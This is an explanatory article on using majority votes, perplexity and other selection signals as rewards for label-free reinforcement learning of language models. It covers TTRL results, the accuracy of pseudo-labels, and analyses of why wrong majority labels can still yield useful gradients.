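# Majority vote, perplexity and other selection signals as rewards for training language models

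## What is a selection signal, and how can it serve as a reward?

A selection signal is a rule for scoring, picking or combining several answers that a language model has given to the same question, without a correct answer to compare them with. The best-known rule takes the most common answer, another takes the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, and a third has the model read all the answers and choose one. Researchers first used such rules to get better answers from models that were already trained. More recently, they have used them to train models. The rule replaces the answer key, and reinforcement learning makes the answers the rule favours more likely.

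### Choosing among several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response on every run. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy. A rollout is one complete response drawn from the policy. Eight runs on one maths problem give eight rollouts, and several may reach the same number through different steps.

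Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many rollouts, and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, should agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 rollouts per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, up from 56.5% with a single response built by always taking the most probable token. The method needed no labels or extra training.

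The same paper also tested the model's probabilities as a guide, with less success. Keeping only the rollout with the highest log-probability helped much less than voting. Weighting each vote by the rollout's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain count, because the model had given its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability.

Best-of-N, the other old selection method, scores each of N rollouts and returns the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the scores came from a verifier, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is correct, which ranked 100 rollouts per problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of verifier on 500 problems held out from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. Those 500 are now the standard benchmark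 MATH-500. A verifier trained on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote, while one trained on human judgments of every step did much better and solved 78.2% of the problems. Both verifiers learned from labels. Without labels, best-of-N needs another source of scores, such as the policy's own probabilities or its own choice.

All of these methods have the drawback of needing several rollouts for every question. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports a fairly typical gain from the extra computing. A compressed version of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 69.9% on MATH-500 with one response and 77.5% with a vote over eight. (Two responses gave 70.0%, as expected, since a vote between two different answers is a tie.) The gain may justify eight times the computing on a hard problem, but the extra computing is needed again for the next question. Wang and colleagues acknowledged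 this drawback and suggested training the model on the voted answers, so that it gives the better answer in a single run.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a rollout, some procedure gives it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-reward rollouts become more likely. For math problems, a short program can compute the reward by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

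A raw reward is hard to interpret without a baseline. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right and a great deal on one that it almost never does. An older algorithm, PPO, handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

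A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference model, usually the model from which training started.

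For example, in a group of eight rollouts, four might end in the answer 12, three in 7 and one in 30. If the answer key lists 12, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the key listed 7 instead, only three rollouts would be correct, the mean would fall to 0.375, and the advantages would be about +1.29 for the correct rollouts and −0.77 for the rest. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in the group are correct.

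If all eight rollouts give the same answer, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The size of an advantage also depends on the formula used for the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would turn the ±1 above into about ±0.94.

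### Why labels are scarce

All of this requires an answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that automatic scoring still requires human work, because every new task needs its own answer, test or judgment. These are expensive in expert fields. Lightman and colleagues' better verifier, for example, took 800,000 human labels on individual steps, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that money may stop helping once a model matches the experts in a field, because it becomes hard to find anyone who can supply a reliable key.

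The severity of the shortage depends on the kind of task. In a short-answer task, a program can extract the final answer and check whether it equals another. Examples include MATH-500 and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 (Mathematical Association of America). Extraction still takes some care. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that an early multiple-choice grader for *Medmarks*, their suite of medical benchmarks, marked correct answers as wrong because of formatting. The problem was worst with small models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a concise answer.

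Open-ended tasks call for prose, and many different replies can be good. HealthBench, the main example in this field, consists of 5,000 free-form conversations about health. A judge (a language model that grades text) scores the replies against physician-written criteria. Two good replies to a worried patient may not share a single sentence, so an equality test is useless. Warner and colleagues report that they also turned to judge models because of problems with the older options. Human graders are expensive, and word-overlap measures tend to fail when two texts express the same thing in different words.

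The shortage of labels is real for tasks like HealthBench but mostly artificial for competition mathematics. The MATH problems come with answers, which researchers who study label-free training hide from the training algorithm and then use to measure the result. Mathematics is convenient for this research because they can check how often a signal was right, but this also means much of the evidence comes from the area where people need the technique least.

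### From choosing an answer to giving a reward

GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each question, and a majority vote or a best-of-N choice needs such a group. The selection rule can therefore use the same rollouts, and its output can replace r_i in the formula above in two ways.

The direct way, which He and colleagues call a certainty-based reward, scores each rollout by how confident the model was while writing it. The score might be the average log-probability of the rollout's tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average, so if the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the model was more confident. This method doesn't require extracting an answer, and it compares rollouts with each other only through GRPO's own averaging.

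The indirect way takes two steps, which Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, set out in general form:

1. Estimate a target from the group. For a short-answer task the target can be a bare answer such as "12", a pseudo-label. For an open-ended task it is a whole response, a pseudo-reference, which the rule either picks from the rollouts or writes afresh from them.
2. Score every rollout against the target. With a pseudo-label, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With a pseudo-reference, something has to assess how well each rollout measures up to it, and that usually means a judge.

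The two steps are independent, so a researcher can change the way of finding the target and leave the scoring alone.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) implements the simplest case, in which the majority answer is the pseudo-label. Its reward function, a few lines of code, extracts the answers, counts them, and gives 1 to every rollout that matches the most common one. In the earlier group of eight, now without an answer key, the most common answer is 12, with four votes (a "majority" vote needs only a plurality). The four rollouts that gave it receive +1 and the others −1. If 12 is correct, the update is the same one the answer key would have produced. If the correct answer is 7, the update makes four wrong rollouts more likely and three right ones less likely, and the procedure has no way to detect the error.

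The rollouts used for the vote don't have to be the same set used for training. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per question for the vote and then trained on 32 of them. Jayalath and colleagues used a single group of eight. Having a model write a pseudo-reference adds about as much compute as one more rollout, and grading the rollouts against it adds a batch of short yes-or-no calls to the judge.

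Training on a selection signal is attractive because it moves computation from use to training. Producing Jayalath and colleagues' written pseudo-reference at answer time takes nine generations per question: eight rollouts and the text that combines them. The trained model generates one response. But this saving matters only if the model is then used on new questions. On HealthBench, Jayalath and colleagues tested on 500 conversations held out of training, so the comparison is fair. On MATH-500, both they and Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 test problems, without the answers, so training had already used many rollouts on each test question.

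The signals require different tools, which largely determines where each can be used. The table separates what a rule needs to score or choose responses from what is needed to turn the result into a reward for every rollout.

| Signal | What the rule does | Needed to score or choose | Needed to reward each rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label | Answer extractor and equality test | The same |
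| Own-output perplexity | Scores each rollout by the average log-probability of its tokens, or picks the rollout with the lowest perplexity | Probabilities of the sampled tokens | Nothing more for a direct score; an extractor or a judge after a pick |
| Entropy | Scores each rollout by how concentrated the next-token distributions were along the way | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Nothing more |
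| Self-certainty | Scores each rollout by how far those distributions were, on average, from giving every token equal probability | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Nothing more |
| The model's own pick | Has the policy read the whole group and choose the best rollout | The policy acting as judge | An extractor or a judge |
| Mutual predictability | Picks the rollout that is most probable when the model has all the others in its prompt | Token probabilities | An extractor or a judge |
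| Synthesis | Has a frozen copy of the starting model read the group and write a new response | One extra generation | An extractor or a judge |

The majority vote is the only signal that needs an extractor to make its choice, so it is the only one that cannot be used on open-ended tasks at all. The confidence scores use only numbers that the model already computes, so they require the least extra computation and, in principle, apply to the widest range of tasks. However, Yang and colleagues warn that low perplexity means the policy was likely to write a response, which does not establish that the response is correct.

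The judge also warrants some caution because it can bring in outside knowledge. In Jayalath and colleagues' HealthBench experiments, the models in training had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded their rollouts. The reward used no physician's criteria, but it did depend on a separate commercial model.

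## How does a majority vote become a reward, and what does training on it achieve?

Researchers used majority answers to select training text before they used them as rewards. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM-540B, the Google model from the self-consistency experiments, write 32 solutions to each training question from six benchmarks. They discarded every solution that disagreed with the majority answer and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the rest, without checking whether the majority was right. On the GSM8K test questions, accuracy with a single response rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. Voting with the original model had given 74.4%, so a single response from the fine-tuned model was nearly as accurate as the original model's vote.

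On three of the six benchmarks, the fine-tuned model's single response beat the original model's majority vote, by up to 3.9 points. A model that perfectly copied its original majority answers would only have matched the vote, but the test questions were new, so the model had not been trained on majority answers to them. The method also needed a capable model to start with. UL2, a much weaker public model, improved only from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K.

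Fine-tuning on the winning answers ignores the losing ones, but Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used both in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. They sampled eight solutions per question from Llama-3 8B and paired one that gave the most-voted answer with one that gave the least-voted. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gave more weight to pairs with a wider gap in votes. Two rounds raised GSM8K accuracy from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 56.7% after two rounds of Huang and colleagues' method and 64.3% after preference training on the true answers.

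Part of this success came from skipping questions where no answer got enough votes. On MATH, Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes an answer needed to be used for training. With a threshold of 10%, they had 6,700 pairs, and the model scored 15.4% on the test after one round. Requiring half the votes left 1,800 cleaner pairs and raised the score to 17.4%. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and the score fell to 14.8%.

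They also trained on test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, because it has no public training set. They did not use the solutions, and accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%. In April 2025, Zuo and colleagues published test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which focuses entirely on training on test questions without their answers.

### How TTRL uses the vote

*Semantic Voting* (2025) lists TTRL as the latest method in this line. The earlier methods used the vote to choose training text or preference pairs, while TTRL turns it into the reward described in the previous section. TTRL samples 64 responses to each test question, uses all of them to decide the pseudo-label, and trains on only 32 of them in the GRPO update to save compute. Zuo and colleagues take a new vote each time a question comes up, with the model's current weights. They set the temperature, which controls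 how random the sampling is, to 0.6 for most models and to 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and for models with long reasoning.

They trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, with 10 episodes for MATH-500 and 80 for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the model wrote about 5,000 responses to each AIME question. That is a lot of computing for 30 answers, so the method makes more sense as a test of the reward than as a practical way to answer a small set of questions.

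Suppose eight responses end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 5 and 9. As in the earlier example, each 12 gets an advantage of +1 and every other answer gets −1, so the two 7s get the same penalty as the 5 and the 9. If 7 is the correct answer, the update moves the model in the wrong direction on six of the eight responses, but it still correctly penalizes the 5 and the 9. If all the responses in a group give the same answer, the group provides no training signal, even if that answer is wrong.

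More generally, if a share p of the group matches the pseudo-label, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each matching response then gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When six of eight match, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. When only two of eight match, they are +1.73 and −0.58, so the two matching responses get the same total positive advantage as the six. This is a problem because Huang and colleagues had found that answers with fewer votes are more often wrong. Prasad and colleagues' weighting by vote margin dealt with this, but the plain TTRL reward has no such weighting.

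Sampling 64 responses makes the vote more stable, but it doesn't correct the result if the model favors a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a simplified case with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct. The chance that the majority of m responses differs from the answer the model favors is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. With ρ = 0.6, the binomial formula gives a wrong majority about 27% of the time with 9 responses and about 5% with 65. With ρ = 0.4, adding responses makes the vote less accurate, and the majority is wrong 73% of the time with 9 and 95% with 65.

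### What the first experiments found

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training for most of the models Zuo and colleagues tested. Scores are averages over several sampled responses per question, usually 16. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
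|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
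| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

The best-known result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had already specialized for mathematics. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so this is about eight more correct answers. The same model's gain on MATH-500, from 46.7% to 83.4%, is better evidence because that test has far more questions. The Llama and Mistral models also improved on MATH-500, but by 5 to 18 points, and the Mistral models' AIME scores hardly changed.

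The results are weakest on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse and the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained about one point. Both models started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a majority vote among near-guesses makes a poor label. The two models in the table with the highest starting scores on GPQA also gained the most, at 4.5 and 4.9 points.

Zuo and colleagues also split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder questions. But before training, the model did almost as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, so something other than mathematical difficulty was probably lowering its scores. Its responses also became much shorter during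 training.

All these scores come from the questions the model trained on. To see whether the improvement carried over, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others, where it also improved. A month after TTRL, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They used the same reward and model but kept training and test questions apart. They trained on three sets of problems without the answers: 12,000 from MATH, 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO, and 919 from old AIME papers. They averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best point, each run roughly doubled the original model's score, so the gains don't depend on training on the test questions.

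### Beating the original vote

The claim that drew the most attention was that the model outperforms the majority vote it was trained on. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-response score after training was more than 20 points higher than the score of a 16-response vote before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its initial 64-response vote on every benchmark where Zuo and colleagues compared the two. They describe the initial vote as the upper limit of traditional self-training, although Huang and colleagues had already reported results above that limit on some held-out tests in 2022.

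When the majority answer to a question is already correct, training can make the policy give that answer more often. In the group of eight above, going from four 12s to eight would raise single-response accuracy from 50% to 100% without changing the vote. This effect can raise the average only as far as the initial vote's accuracy. To go beyond that, the majority on some questions has to change from wrong to right. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that reinforces a sound method on one problem may make the correct answer to another common enough to win the next vote and be rewarded. The AMC run fits this account, since the vote's accuracy and the single-response average rose together.

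Zuo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces better labels. An experiment by Shafayat and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They took majority answers from the original model once and used them as fixed labels throughout training. Held-out performance was about the same as with fresh votes, and training was more stable. What the model learned from the correctly labeled questions seems to have been enough to produce the improvement.

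They also trained on the test questions themselves and compared the accuracy of a 32-response vote before and after training. The gain was "relatively limited". By the end, the model gave a single answer to nearly every question, so its average and vote accuracy would have been almost identical. This result is hard to reconcile with a 20-point gain over the vote. The two teams used different models and settings, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

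A large part of a gain can come from the model concentrating probability on answers it already favored. In Zuo and colleagues' additional results, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 both before and after training when it always took its most probable token, and only its average over random samples went up. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 16.7% to 43.3% under the same rule, so concentration can't fully explain its gain.

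### Comparison with the true answers

Training on the test questions with their real answers gives a useful upper bound for majority-vote training, though it would be cheating in any normal evaluation. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on MATH-500, and the accuracy curve for majority-vote training stayed close to the one for true labels.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the two methods give identical rewards whenever the majority answer is correct, and a competent model's majority is usually correct on MATH-500. AIME 2024 would be a harder test, since most of the initial votes there were wrong, but the paper shows the comparison only for MATH-500. Shafayat and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by using separate training and test sets. Training by majority vote on the MATH and old AIME questions matched the best scores from training with the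 true answers. On the more difficult DAPO questions, it reached about 75% of the score that true labels eventually gave, and then accuracy fell while the labeled run kept improving.

Zuo and colleagues also compared their models with published ones trained on labeled data. Choosing the most probable token at each step, their version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.2% on MATH-500, compared with 83.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which used 3.1 million labeled examples. They acknowledge that this comparison seems unfair, since only their model had trained on the 500 test questions.

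### Results on newer models

Later researchers have mostly run TTRL as a baseline for their own improvements, so they have no reason to exaggerate its gains. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), whose method *TTVS* adds reworded versions of the test questions, report that plain TTRL raised Qwen3-4B from 64.0% to 85.0% on MATH-500, from 10.0% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, and from 26.3% to 43.0% on GPQA. The early failure on GPQA was therefore not a general rule. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 13.1% to 22.2% on GPQA, but both scores are below chance. Presumably the model often failed to produce a usable answer at first, and training partly fixed that.

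Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same method on the same Qwen3-4B and got quite different results. Its score rose from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500 and from 3.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, where the gain was twice as large as in Bai and colleagues' run. Because results vary this much between teams, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size. On the newer AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues report a rise from 1.8% to 33.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.4% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored zero before and after training.

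The choice of training questions also affects the outcome. *SelectTTRL* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on only 35% of the target questions, chosen using a measure computed from the model's internal representations. The trained model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, against 33.3% when trained on randomly chosen questions. This is a difference of three questions out of 30, so it is suggestive at best. Still, the paper plausibly explains the difference by saying that the model has little left to learn from easy questions and that very hard ones tend to produce unreliable majorities.

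Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse on some questions. Lin and colleagues tracked three models on every problem in AIME 2025 and MATH-500 during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems at the start, and training mainly made them more consistent on these. Only 0.7% counted as newly learned, while 21.6% were degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but became less accurate. If newly solved problems are this rare, most of the improvement in these runs came from concentrating on answers the model already tended to give.

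The share of problems that degraded varied widely by model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet the Llama model's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Perfect answers to every other problem would account for only 46 of those 52.1 points, so the model must still have solved many of the "degraded" problems some of the time.

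## Why can training on the majority answer help when the majority is wrong?

In the best-known TTRL result, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and its score tripled, from 12.9% to 40.2%, even though many of the labels were wrong. The majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions at the start, and this label accuracy rarely passed 50% later. But reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match what the true answer would have given, was 92% at the start and stayed above 75%. Wrong labels often still gave correct rewards, an effect that Zuo and colleagues named "Lucky Hit" and considered the most basic reason TTRL works on hard questions.

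### The Lucky Hit account

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 7, 3, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, so the two rollouts that answered 12 receive a reward of 1 when they should receive 0. The other six receive 0, as they would with an answer key, so six of the eight rewards are right.

This depends on the model's mistakes being scattered. If the pseudo-label is wrong, only rollouts that match it or have the correct answer get incorrect rewards. Both groups were small on AIME 2024, where the base model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its predictions. A weaker model can therefore get more accurate rewards than a stronger one. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives the model its rewards as messages in the prompt, reports the same pattern on AIME 2024, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct.

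The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why the model improves. In the example, scoring against the true answer would give all eight rollouts a reward of 0, so the group would provide no training signal. Scoring against the vote gives each rollout that answered 12 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Compared with the true reward, the vote only adds a push toward a wrong answer. No rollout reached the correct answer, 100, so nothing in the group directly makes that answer more likely.

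Reward accuracy also overstates how useful the rewards are when a model is usually wrong. With 12.9% of responses correct, a rule that gave every rollout 0 would be right about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. In a more extreme case, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 by majority vote, and only 61.4% of the rewards were correct. The all-zero rule would have been right roughly 80 to 86% of the time, but the model still improved from 14.0% to 20.2% with majority vote.

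Reward accuracy also understates the damage that incorrect rewards do. In a MATH-500 run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen and colleagues found that reward accuracy hardly changed, from 94.67% at the start to 94.21% at the end. By then, 82% of the errors were false positives, meaning positive rewards for wrong responses. Lucky Hit offers no protection when the wrong answers agree with each other. In an example Shen and colleagues give, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those 4 get the right reward. The 18 wrong rollouts that agree get an advantage of about +0.88 each, and the 10 correct ones get −1.13.

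Most of the AIME gain has a simpler explanation. The majority answer was correct on 37% of the questions, or about 11 out of 30. If training made the model give those 11 answers every time, it would score 37%, close to its final 40.2%. Training on the wrong majorities didn't have to help, as long as it did little harm elsewhere.

### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

More votes make a label steadier, but they can't correct it if the model favors a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues separate these two sources of error exactly in their two-answer case, where ρ is the probability that a single rollout is correct and m is an odd number of rollouts. The population majority is the answer that would win if the model produced infinitely many rollouts. The decomposition uses three quantities for each question:

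- B, the population-majority bias, is 1 if the population majority is wrong (ρ below ½) and 0 if it is right.
- V, the finite-rollout variation, is the probability that m rollouts produce a different winner from the population majority.
- U is the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong.

If B = 0, the label is wrong only when the sample misses the population majority, so U = V. If B = 1, a miss is the only way to get the right label, so U = 1 − V. One formula covers both cases:

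U = B + (1 − 2B)V

The sample misses only if the share of correct rollouts falls on the opposite side of ½ from ρ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent draws falls far from its expected value, then gives the bound quoted earlier, V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

With m = 31 and ρ = 0.7, the exponent is −2 × 31 × 0.04 = −2.48, so the label is wrong at most about 8% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, V has the same limit but B is now 1, so the label is wrong at least about 92% of the time. (The bound is loose. The exact binomial figures are about 1% and 99%.)

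As m grows, V shrinks toward 0, so the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model favors a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question on AMC and found that larger samples gave steadier labels and smoother training. Their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only the unsteadiness in the labels, because the bias generally can't be detected without outside information.

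Competition problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) extends the bound to K answers. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, the chance of a wrong label after m rollouts is at most (K − 1)exp(−mΔ²/2), which reduces to Wang and colleagues' bound when K = 2. When Δ is small, the bound is useful only with many rollouts. For example, if the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and each of eight wrong answers 10% of the time, the bound at 64 rollouts is still above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

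An answer's share of the votes predicts its correctness least well in the middle of the range. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B to each MATH-500 problem. Very common answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either and were a major source of false rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. It also describes how training on a wrong label makes the wrong answer more likely, which increases its share of the next vote.

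The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-response majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% in Zuo and colleagues' experiment. Teaching the model to repeat its original majority answers would have left that accuracy at 66.4%, so the majority must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. The reasoning above can't explain this change because it treats each question separately, which implies that a question with a wrong majority should only get worse.

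### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of wrong labels should be assessed across a whole batch of questions rather than one question at a time. For each question, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights so that rewarded rollouts become more likely. It then adds these gradients together and makes a single change to the weights, which all the questions share, so a wrong label matters only if it alters the sum.

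Most labels barely affect the model's output on their own question. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. For the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the whole majority-vote update would make correct responses more likely on 82% of 76 questions with wrong majorities.

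This works only if the errors largely cancel. The sum of 100 arrows of equal length is about 10 times as long as one arrow if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as long if they all point the same way. Similarly, if the useful parts of the gradients share a direction and the errors do not, the useful part outweighs the errors in a large batch.

Wilson and colleagues put this into a formula. They split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. A change in the first part only makes the step shorter or longer, while the second part, which they call misdirection, turns it. Let R be the length of the misdirection relative to the true-label update. For B questions (here a count, not the bias above), of which a share ε have wrong labels,

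R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)c_e) / (1 + (B − 1)c_g)

Here s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of one question's error and of its true-label gradient. The average cosine between two questions' errors is c_e, and c_g is the same for true-label gradients. (A cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

This example uses ε = 0.5, equal lengths and c_g = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (c_e = 0), increasing the number of questions from 256 to 25,600 lowers R from 0.29 to 0.03. If c_e is also 0.02, the same increase lowers R only from 0.54 to 0.50. A large batch can therefore overcome a high error rate only if the errors are not shared.

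To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed gradients under different rewards for the same rollouts. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between true-label gradients was 0.022 for questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 for those with a wrong one. Between the vote's errors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as with random rewards. They then estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected true-label update on five Qwen and Llama models, correcting for noise from the limited set of questions. This cosine was within error of 1 on all five, though the intervals for the Llama models were wide.

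The most convincing test kept the error rate fixed and changed only which responses were mislabeled. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the direction of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's update intact, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 between it and the true-reward update (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Flipping the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right lowered the cosine to 0.29. With about 31% flipped this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

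If each binary reward r flips at random with probability ε, its expected value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.3, the signal keeps 40% of its strength, and the flips add noise that averages out.

The true labels give no gradient for a group with no correct rollout, like the one in the Lucky Hit example. The main comparison therefore left out such groups, along with every other group whose rollouts all had the same true reward, which removed 92 of the 256 questions in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch. Putting them back left the estimated direction almost unchanged, at 0.985, but raised the relative misdirection in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The push toward 12 is therefore real, but it seems to be mostly noise that other questions can cancel, though not completely in a batch of 256.

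Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority labels and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the other 68 changed from right to wrong. Almost none of the 134 problems were in the training data, so the corrections must have come mostly from what the model learned on other problems.

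But the vote is not as good as an answer key over a whole run. On all of MATH-500, single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true ones. The accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, but to 84.5% with true ones. Wilson and colleagues found that the vote's errors shared a small component from one step to the next, so they accumulated slightly faster than pure noise. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single model from the Qwen family, whose models can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

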